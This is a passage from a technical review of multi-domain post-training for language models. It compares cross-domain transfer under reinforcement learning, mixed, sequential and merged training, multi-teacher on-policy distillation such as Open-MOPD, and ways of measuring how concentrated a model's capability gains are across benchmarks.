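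Training in one domain can also raise scores in another by teaching the model how to format its answers. Code training raised the base model's score on logic-grid puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, but raised the instruction-tuned model's score only from 31.5% to 32.1%. The apparent transfer from programming to logic may therefore be mostly practice at presenting an answer.

Yin and colleagues had similar problems with code. After one pass through the mathematics prompts with a verifier, their model scored 7.3% on HumanEval, far below the untrained model's 58.5%, but after five passes it scored 81.1%. They attribute the early scores mainly to how quickly each run learned the response format. Their 8-billion-parameter base model often wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, and correcting this raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. For mathematics,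 they checked the errors directly. Faulty reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20–22%, while format errors had affected only 1.8% before training, so the gain came mostly from better reasoning.

The way a developer scores tasks in one domain can determine whether training on them helps or hurts performance in another. One of the puzzle datasets in the study by Li, Pan and colleagues was so hard that the model rarely filled in a whole grid correctly. When the model was rewarded only for complete solutions, training collapsed and its MATH-500 score fell from 56.4% to as low as 41.8%. Training on the same puzzles with partial credit for each correct cell raised the score to 69.0%.

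### Skills from pretraining

Some domains may improve easily with training on other domains because the model already has most of the skill. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on six domains, using 3,000 examples from each. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will output, or which input it received) improved much less unless the model trained on them directly.

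Their explanation is that pretraining includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning only has to draw out those skills, and examples from another domain can do that. The other three domains, they argue, require the model to learn something new. Yin and colleagues' results fit the first half of this explanation. Training on 1,000 chat prompts gave the same HumanEval gain as training on 5,000, and about 63% of the MATH-500 gain. So few chat prompts could hardly have taught the model to program.

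Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their whole dataset, Guru, and compared it with the untrained model. The trained model did better on AIME problems with a single attempt, but the untrained model caught up when both had 64 attempts at each problem. On logic-grid puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead, which suggests it had learned to solve puzzles that it couldn't before. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead on AIME too, so whether training teaches a new skill or draws out an existing one may depend on model size.

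Pretraining exposure can't be the whole explanation, however. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains improved scores on easy benchmarks such as MATH-500 and HumanEval much more than on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench. The study did not measure how often each kind of task appeared in the pretraining data. Logic and simulation tasks also had low starting scores, so difficulty could produce the same pattern.

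The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, the harder programming benchmark, barely changed, from 11.1% to 10.7%. Selecting hard problems to improve mathematics can therefore worsen performance on some easier tasks in other domains.

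Training on all six domains together worked about as well on each benchmark as training on the matching domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixed run used as many examples from each domain as the separate runs did, so it used six times as many in total as any single-domain run. The results show little interference between domains, but they don't compare equal amounts of training.

### Where the studies disagree

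The clearest disagreement is over whether mathematics training harms coding:

| Study | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised training | LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 70.1 | 66.5 |
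| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HumanEval | 82.9 | 80.5 |

The 24-point gain and the small losses probably have more to do with the starting models and the prompts than with mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base had the most to gain from learning to present a program properly. The supervised training in *To Mix or To Merge* included 3.9 million coding examples, so its model should have learned the format before reinforcement learning began. The paper's 3.7-point gain is therefore the best estimate here of transfer to programming skill itself, although it comes from one training run.

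Supervised training may also explain why mathematics seems to improve after almost any training in one study but not in another. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts produced nearly the whole MATH-500 gain. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that agent training raised AIME 2024 scores by 1.6 points, while mathematics training raised them by 21.6. Both studies began with the same base model, but in the second, supervised training had already brought out much of the skill the model had gained in pretraining. MATH-500 is also much easier than AIME. Yin and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens during training, compared with about 32,000 in the other study, so their models had less opportunity to learn the long reasoning that hard problems need.

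Studies disagree about whether training in other domains improves performance on puzzles. Li, Pan and colleagues found that mathematics helps, while Cheng and colleagues found little benefit from other domains. Most of the gain that Li, Pan and colleagues found came from logic-grid puzzles on which the base model had scored almost zero. When they trained the instruction-tuned model on mathematics, its score on the logic-grid puzzles fell from 31.5% to 24.6%, though it improved on Knights and Knaves. Cheng and colleagues used their own logic-grid puzzles to test two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. Both scored 1% or less, while Cheng and colleagues' model trained on all six domains scored 39.4%.

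In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 existing open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science, agent planning, coding and instruction following. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. But the models were trained in different ways, and the training method affected how well their gains transferred.

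In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while versions given supervised training on written solutions often lost general abilities. Supervised training also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already produces, whereas supervised training teaches it to imitate answers from another source. Supervised training isn't always harmful, though. In *To Mix or To Merge*, supervised training on 14 million examples from several domains improved scores on every benchmark in the study.

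The conflicting results on instruction following are harder to reconcile, because both come from reinforcement learning. Mathematics training made Fu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model worse at following instructions, while the mathematics specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* gained 1.1 points on IFEval and 1.7 on IFBench. Fu and colleagues started from a base model that followed instructions poorly, and their test attached instructions to mathematics problems, where long reasoning can distract the model from the instructions. The mathematics specialist had already learned to follow instructions in supervised training and was tested mostly on ordinary requests. Running both tests on both models would show whether the starting point or the type of request explains the difference.

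## Training domains together, in sequence or separately

A developer who wants one model to handle mathematics, code and conversation can train on all three at once, train on them one after another, or train a separate copy of the model on each and then combine the copies. The choice affects which domains can conflict within an update and which skills later training can damage.

### Three procedures

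Mixed RL puts prompts from several domains in each batch and combines their gradients in a single update. The developer chooses the fraction $p_d$ of prompts from each domain, but answer length, tied rewards and gradient size also affect how much each domain contributes to the update. The main risk is interference. Performance in a domain can stall because its contribution is too small, or get worse because another domain's gradient opposes its own.

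In sequential training, each update comes from only one domain. The developer trains on the first domain, continues from the resulting checkpoint with the second, and so on, so the length of each stage controls how much training a domain gets. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade uses this approach. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-MOPD* that each stage can have its own data and settings.

Training domains in sequence risks forgetting. If mathematics came first and the code gradient opposes the mathematics gradient, the model gets worse at mathematics during the code stage. The batches no longer contain mathematics prompts, so little except the KL penalty limits the damage. Forgetting is also why the order of the stages can matter, as it did in Yin and colleagues' runs with a verifier and a reward model. It is a problem in practice too, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses strong intermediate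 checkpoints as teachers to recover abilities the model lost during training.

Separate training starts from several copies of one checkpoint and turns each into a specialist. The domains share no updates at this stage, so they can't interfere, but the developer ends up with several models instead of one. The cheapest way to combine them is to merge their parameters. If $\theta_0$ is the shared checkpoint and $\theta_d$ is the specialist for domain $d$, *task arithmetic* adds up the changes:

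$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_d(\theta_d-\theta_0)$$

With $K$ specialists and $\lambda=1/K$, the merged model is a plain average of the specialists and keeps $1/K$ of each one's change. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more of each change but moves the merged model further from the checkpoint, and at that distance the changes may no longer work well together. A specialist's influence depends on $\lambda$ and on how far its training moved the parameters.

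### Learning from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains a new student, usually from the same checkpoint as the specialists. The student writes answers to prompts from every domain. For each prompt, the matching specialist acts as the teacher and computes the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_d p_d\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_d,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

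where $D_d$ is the set of prompts from domain $d$ and $\pi_d$ is its teacher. In practice, developers can use $\log\pi_d-\log\pi_\theta$ as the advantage of each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is $\log 4=1.39$ and the token becomes more likely. With the two probabilities swapped, the advantage is −1.39.

The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score per answer, and it can learn from a prompt even if all its answers are wrong. Because the student writes the answers, the feedback also covers its own mistakes, which isn't true of supervised training on a teacher's answers. But the objective doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so the student learns the teacher's errors as well.

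Each domain's share of the update depends on the same factors as in mixed RL, except that the gap between student and teacher replaces the reward-based advantage. A domain's share therefore tends to shrink as the student catches up with that domain's teacher. The risk is that the student stops improving before it has learned everything the specialist teachers can do.

### What developers use

Multi-teacher distillation has become common among developers of large open-weight models. Gao and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and the smaller agent model Agents-A1 as examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, add Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, also mention that GLM-5's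 developers used on-policy distillation, though for reasoning rather than explicitly for merging domains.

| Model | Organisation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed RL, with general prompts only near the end |
| Qwen3 | General RL over a wide range of tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists generate training data for one model, then mixed RL |
| Nemotron-Cascade | One domain after another |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | One domain after another, with distillation from intermediate teachers |
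| MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Distillation from domain specialists |
| Agents-A1 | Distillation from six domain teachers |
| Kimi K3 | Distillation from nine teachers that differ in domain and reasoning effort |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Distillation from more than ten teachers |

Distillation appeals to developers partly for practical reasons. Park and colleagues note that developers can work on each domain's rewards and training environment independently, and can use models smaller than the final one. The trend toward distillation therefore doesn't show that it produces the best model.

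### Where plain distillation fell short

Gao and colleagues tested the options on SmolLM3-3B-Base, an open three-billion-parameter model. They first trained it with supervision on mathematics, code and instruction following, then used GRPO to train one specialist per domain from the resulting checkpoint. They also trained a student from that checkpoint to learn from all three specialists. They used domain labels to match each prompt to its specialist, so routing errors can't explain the results.

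The main measure is the *recovery rate*, the share of the specialists' improvement that another model or set of models achieves:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{model's score}-\text{starting score}}{\text{specialists' score}-\text{starting score}}$$

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
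| Three specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |
| Three students, one teacher each | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 | 88.0% |
| Mixed RL | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Parameter average | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 | 32.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

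In the row with three students, distilling each specialist into its own student lowered scores by only 0.80 points on average. Distilling all three into one student lowered them by another 3.50 points, so most of the loss came from sharing a student rather than from distillation itself.

One explanation would be that the teachers contradict each other. To check, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score each token that the student wrote, and measured how far apart the highest and lowest log-probabilities were:

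$$c_t=\max_d\log\pi_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\min_d\log\pi_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The average was 0.126, so the highest probability was typically about 1.13 times the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a value above 1, where the ratio is at least 2.7. Leaving out the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens with the highest values lowered the student's average score by 0.52 to 0.75 points. Large disagreements between teachers are therefore unlikely to be the main problem. But the test doesn't rule out opposing gradients, because small differences in token probabilities can still pull shared parameters in opposite directions.

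Training effort was distributed far more unevenly. In this run, mentioned earlier, instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Sampling more instruction prompts would be a clumsy remedy, since equal token shares would take about 50 times as many if the mathematics and code prompts stayed the same.

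Tokens with a larger gap between student and teacher have a larger effect, so token counts alone don't measure a domain's contribution. Gao and colleagues estimate that contribution as the domain's token share multiplied by its average absolute token reward. Early in training, that average was 0.019 for mathematics, 0.063 for code and 0.091 for instructions. By this estimate, code contributed about 75% of the total and instructions about 2%.

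### Three corrections

The first correction in Open-MOPD equalises token shares. If domain $d$ supplies a fraction $s_d$ of the tokens, the loss on each of its tokens gets the weight

$$w_d=\frac{1/3}{s_d}$$

This comes to about 0.7 for mathematics and code and 33 for instructions. Equal token shares don't keep the contributions equal, though. Within 25 steps, the estimated contribution of instructions fell from 48.7% to about 9%, because the student quickly closed most of the gap to the instruction teacher.

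A developer might try to restore the balance by giving more weight to domains with small gaps. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the run collapsed at step 74. As the student caught up on instructions, their weight more than tripled, which sped up learning there, shrank the gap further and raised the weight again. The second correction therefore does the opposite and gives more weight to domains with larger gaps:

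$$\tilde w_d=w_d\,\frac{m_d}{m_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $m_d$ is a running average of the domain's absolute token reward, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of $m_d$ over the domains. The ratio stays between 0.05 and 20, and a final rescaling keeps the total size of the loss unchanged.

The third correction, *reward refresh*, matters when a developer makes several updates from one batch of answers. The student changes after the first update, but the stored rewards are still based on its old probabilities. Reward refresh recomputes the student's probabilities before each update and reuses the teacher's. This adds no measurable time because the training step already computes the student's probabilities.

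| Training | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One update per batch of answers* | | | | | |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Equal token shares | 20.55 | 19.57 | 47.53 | 29.22 | 53% |
| Equal shares and gap weighting | 21.00 | 19.31 | 49.50 | 29.94 | 64% |
| *Four updates per batch, larger batches* | | | | | |
| Plain distillation | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 29.28 | 54% |
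| Equal shares and gap weighting | 23.05 | 21.07 | 47.16 | 30.43 | 71% |
| All three corrections | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

The jump from 35.6% to 83.4% overstates the effect of the corrections, because the batch settings changed as well. With the same settings, the improvement is from 54% to 83.4%. Old rewards can't explain the original 35.6%, since that run made only one update per batch.

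Equalising token shares had the clearest effect, raising the instruction score by almost four points and changing the other two by no more than a point. The case is weaker for gap weighting, which gave code more than half of the weighted tokens on average and cut the share of instructions from 34.5% early in training to 17.1% late. Yet with one update per batch, the code score fell slightly and the instruction score rose by two points. The instruction scores come from one answer per prompt, so some of the change in them may be noise.

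Task arithmetic reached 71.7% with no training beyond that of the specialists, and had the highest code score. Open-MOPD's lead over it comes almost entirely from instruction following. A developer who already has specialists should probably try merging them before distillation.

### Distillation on images and text

Distillation did better against mixed RL in a study of models that interpret images. In *MMVistaReason*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on two groups of tasks: real-world tasks, such as counting, spatial questions and finding items on a computer screen, and analytical tasks, such as mathematics, science, logic and charts. After supervised training, they trained one specialist per group, with a language model judging whether each final answer matched the reference. They kept only prompts that the supervised model solved between one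 and seven times in eight attempts, which avoided many of the tied rewards that waste training.

They tried distillation with the KL divergence in both directions. The reverse direction, used in the objective above, mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The forward direction penalises it for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours. These are averages over 15 benchmarks:

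| Training | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Mixed RL | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 72.3 | 74.4 |

The better distilled model at each size recovered nearly 90% of the specialists' gains by Gao and colleagues' measure, while mixed RL recovered roughly a fifth at 4B and a third at 9B. Choosing the better KL direction after seeing the scores favours distillation slightly, but even the worse direction beat mixed RL by a full point at both sizes.

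Mixed RL also made the 4-billion-parameter model worse than its supervised starting point on seven of the 15 benchmarks, by up to 0.7 points. At 9 billion parameters, scores fell on four benchmarks, by up to 0.3 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the larger model's greater capacity. That is plausible, but many of these differences are small enough to be noise, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

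The loss function is one likely reason plain distillation worked so much better here than for Gao and colleagues. Lin and colleagues average the loss within each answer first, so long answers don't outweigh short ones, and they balance the prompts between the two groups. Agents-A1 similarly normalises its loss across answers and domains.

### Harder problems and combined skills

A student can match its teachers on the tasks it trained on and still lose ability elsewhere. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, and trained specialists on three mathematics datasets: GSM8K (school problems), MATH and DAPO. They then distilled the specialists, singly and in combination, and compared the results with mixed RL. Distilled students scored between 96% and 103% of their teachers' averages on GSM8K and MATH-500. On the harder AMC and AIME competitions, every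 kind of training left the average below that of the original model:

| Training | Change on harder mathematics |
|---|---|
| Specialists | −11.4 points |
| Students with one specialist as teacher | −8.6 points |
| Mixed RL | −15.7 points |
| Students with several specialists as teachers | −11.2 points |
| Students with the larger Qwen3-32B as teacher | −3.0 points |

The choice of harder benchmarks exaggerates the problem somewhat. A benchmark counted as close to the training data if every specialist kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so the harder benchmarks are those on which at least one specialist lost 3% or more of that score. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between distillation and mixed RL in the same way, and a small controlled experiment avoids it altogether. In that experiment, a teacher learned arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 steps. Its student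 acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps.

Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. Suppose the original model is near a local optimum for a skill, so that any small change $\Delta\theta$ makes it worse. The loss is then approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

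where $H$ describes how sharply performance falls in each direction. Halving the change without altering its direction would reduce the loss to a quarter. In the mathematics runs, the distilled students' parameter changes were on average 48% as large as those from mixed RL, which would predict 23% of the forgetting. The actual figure was 71%. The size of the change can therefore be only part of the explanation, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it causes the difference.

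Broader data helped more. Adding 10% of prompts from OpenR1, a more varied mathematics dataset, to GSM8K and using Qwen3-32B as the teacher produced a student that beat the original model on all five mathematics benchmarks. (For AIME, this test counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is more lenient than the average used in the table.) Another remedy is to include prompts from other domains, with the original model as their teacher. Adding coding prompts in this way raised a GSM8K student's AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, just above the original model's 65.8%, and lowered its GSM8K score by only 0.18 points.

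Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that combine two skills, after training on each skill separately. Distilled students scored 18% to 24% below the best teachers in relative terms. After training on coding and tool use, for example, the student solved 8.05% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 6.63%. The model trained with mixed RL solved 7.79%, and the teacher solved 9.84%. After training on code and long documents, the student improved on both skills, but its score on questions about large code repositories stayed at 44%, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%.

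These teachers were mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion total parameters, and the student had 8 billion, so some of the gap may reflect the student's size rather than a failure to combine skills. Mixed RL scored 46% on the code repositories, but scores there move in steps of two points, so its lead over the distilled student probably comes from a single question.

### Why the rankings differ

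Five comparisons in four studies show how inconsistent the ranking is:

| Study | Student | Teachers | Before | Mixed RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | 4B | Five, 4B | 48.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | 3B | Three, 3B | 25.7 | 29.0 | 28.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 4B | Two, 4B | 70.8 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | 9B | Two, 9B | 72.3 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
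| Park and colleagues | 8B | Four, 4B | 5.0 | 47.7 | 43.1 |

The best explanation for the last row is that the teachers were smaller than the student. Park and colleagues trained four small specialists on logic and number puzzles and distilled them into a model twice their size. The student rose quickly to about the specialists' average of 44.7 and then levelled off, while mixed RL kept improving. The reported scores average five checkpoints from each run, so they already include the benefit of distillation's fast start.

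Their own method keeps the verifier and uses the teachers only as a guide. It compares each specialist with its own starting checkpoint to find the direction $d$, a vector of length one, in which reinforcement learning shifted its preferences for the next token. It then strengthens the part of the student's gradient $g$ that lies along that direction:

$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d^\top g)\,d$$

This rule gives no gradient when the verifier gives none, so the teacher can speed up learning but can't become the target. The student averaged 58.8 and beat the corresponding specialist on every task. These results come from the method's own paper, but the contrast with plain distillation shows the downside of copying a weaker teacher.

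A verifier can also help when the teachers are the same size as the student. In a synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, a tiny model learned two arithmetic operations separately and then had to apply one after the other. After a short supervised warm-up, mixed RL with continued feedback on correctness reached 93% and 90% on the two possible orders, compared with 78% and 74% for distillation, averaged over five seeds. The distilled student still did far better than its specialist teachers, which scored only 1–2%.

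Tuning matters at least as much. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, changing the batch settings raised plain distillation's score from 28.05 to 29.28, moving it from below mixed RL to above it. They then rebalanced distillation but not mixed RL, which would suffer from the same 25-fold difference in answer length if its loss also averaged over tokens. Wang and colleagues tuned their recipes for single tasks but did not tune the balance between tasks for either method. None of these results shows how well a carefully balanced mixed run would do.

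Most of the comparisons also did not give both methods the same total computation. Distillation requires training specialists first, and in *To Mix or To Merge* the mixed run took 58.3% of the GPU hours that the specialist route did. Park and colleagues gave every student the same number of answers to learn from, but that doesn't account for the computation used to train the specialist teachers. Leaving it out is reasonable if a developer already has the specialists. Otherwise, a fair comparison would give the mixed run the extra hours too.

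The conclusion can also depend on the choice of tests. Wang and colleagues' mixed and distilled models both improved on the original on the two mathematics benchmarks closest to their training data. On harder problems, both did worse than a model with no further training, which comparing the two methods only with each other would not show.

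## Measuring how concentrated a model's capabilities are

An average score doesn't show how a model's gains are spread across domains. Two models can each gain ten points on average, one by improving a little in every domain and the other by improving a lot, but only in mathematics. Researchers can measure this *capability concentration* by following one model through training or by comparing the scores of many finished models.

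### Gains and recovery

The simplest measure is the gain $G_d$ in each domain $d$ over a common starting checkpoint. The smallest of these gains shows whether training did little to improve some domain. Using one benchmark per domain from *To Mix or To Merge*, the smallest gain from mathematics training was 0.3 points, on tool use, and the smallest gain from mixed training was 7.3 points, on coding.

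The smallest gain may only identify the domain that was hardest to improve. The coding specialist itself gained only 9.1 points, so the mixed run's coding gain of 7.3 is respectable. Recovery, the measure Gao and colleagues used for Open-MOPD, accounts for this by dividing each gain by the matching specialist's gain. The mixed run recovered 80% of the specialist's gain in coding, 98% in science, 108% in instruction following, 116% in mathematics and 118% in tool use.

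Recovery depends on the choice of specialist. Dividing by the mathematics specialist's larger gain on GPQA, for example, would lower the mixed run's recovery in science from 98% to 69%. A poorly trained specialist inflates every other model's recovery. *ChemOPD* (2026), which calculates recovery separately for each chemistry metric, cautions that recovery describes only improvement, not how much of a specialist's knowledge the student acquired.

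Researchers often report recovery as a single figure. *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, compares the student's overall score with an average of the teachers' scores, each on its own domain. A single figure can hide a neglected domain. In *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), students started from a merge of several teachers and learned from those teachers by distillation. One version of distillation recovered three of the four domains about as fast as the paper's method but lagged on medical questions. Its worst-domain recovery ended at 47.2% for a 4-billion-parameter student and 32.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, compared with 89.4% and 88.0% for the paper's method. The smaller student started at 44% on medical questions and finished lower in all three runs, so distillation removed part of a skill the merge already had.

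Recovery also doesn't measure performance outside the trained domains. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers on a set of agent tasks. Supervised training recovered 99.3%, but scores in other domains fell by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%, and those scores fell by 3.3 points.

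### A concentration index

To express the spread as one number, divide each gain by the total gain and add up the squares of the resulting shares:

$$H=\sum_{d=1}^{n}q_d^2,\qquad q_d=\frac{G_d}{\sum_e G_e}$$

Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, gives the same formula. If no domain gets worse, the index ranges from $1/n$, when all gains are equal, to 1, when one domain accounts for the entire gain.

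*To Mix or To Merge* doesn't report such an index. The values in the last column are this reference's own calculation from the paper's scores:

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA | IFBench | BFCL v3 | Total gain | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | +21.6 | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 | 43.0 | 0.40 |
| Agent only | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.1 | 23.5 | 0.28 |
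| Mixed | +25.2 | +7.3 | +10.9 | +22.8 | +10.7 | 76.9 | 0.24 |

Equal gains across all five domains would give an index of 0.20. The inverse of the index is the number of domains that would produce the same concentration if they had equal gains and the rest had none. It was 2.5 for mathematics training, 3.6 for agent training, and 4.1 for mixed training.

Agent training comes out nearly as balanced as mixed training, although its total gain was less than a third as large. Doubling every gain leaves the index unchanged, so it needs the total beside it. Variance has the opposite weakness. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, a theoretical paper without experiments, use the variance of the gains as a measure of "jaggedness". The variance is 8 for agent training and 52 for mixed training, which makes the mixed run look about six times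 as uneven, mainly because it gained more. The two measures are related by

$$H=\frac1n\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{mean}(G)^2}\right)$$

Losses make the index hard to interpret, because squaring removes the minus sign. Gains of 10, 10 and −15 have a total of 5, so the shares are 2, 2 and −3 and the index is 17. Listing the gains separately is better in such cases.

A more general problem is that points on different benchmarks are not equal units. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits a curve for each benchmark that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. Some curves are steep and others shallow, so the same improvement in capability can add many points on one benchmark and few on another. Two changes to the calculation show how much such choices matter:

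| Calculation | Mathematics only | Agent only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| The other benchmark in each domain | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Each gain as a fraction of the specialist's gain | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

(The second row uses AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6, Humanity's Last Exam and IFEval. It keeps BFCL v3, the study's only tool-use benchmark.)

The ranking is the same in every row, but the values vary widely. For mathematics training, the index rises to 0.67 largely because the model gained 15.8 points on GPQA and only 0.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Measured against the specialists' gains, those from mixed training look almost perfectly even. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single value, though all the rows describe the same few training runs.

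### Patterns across many models

Researchers can compare many finished models, instead of following one through training, to see whether those that do well in one domain also do well in others. A standard tool for this is factor analysis, which separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025).

Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. It then finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

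Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a general capability score.

The second component was only borderline significant compared with components found in random data. It gives positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the missing values from the nearest neighbours in the data, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

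In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. However, some pairs had only a few models in common. A wide range of release dates also raises the correlations, because a model from 2025 outperforms one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

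Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of newer models scoring better. Among 19 models tested on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time, it still explained 77%, so improvement over time accounts for only part of the pattern.

Krakauer also argues that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models.

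Krakauer's other evidence is that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative once he removed the first component. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the first component was nearly a plain average of the five scores, and what remains after subtracting an average has to add up to roughly zero. If the five remainders vary equally, their mean correlation must be about −0.25 even without any specialisation, which is close to the −0.24 he found.

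The general component may also partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance and rose with the number of parameters, and Kearns concludes that it is a proxy for size. When the analysis included size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, two large factors replaced it, explaining 41% and 36%. However, assuming the S-shaped relationship without including size gave nearly the same result, so most of the change seems to come from rescaling the scores. This sensitivity to scaling is another consequence of treating benchmark points as equal units.

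The share of variance that the first factor explains depends on which models and benchmarks a study includes, so it can't be compared directly between studies. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index replaces its single score with scores on four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Four axes predict held-out test results better than one. But the data contain only 6% of the possible test results, and repeated fits produced different axes until the model included assumptions about how human groups rank and how successive releases improve. The four axes therefore depend partly on those assumptions.

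### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component explains so much, and scores would rise together under either. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for that work.

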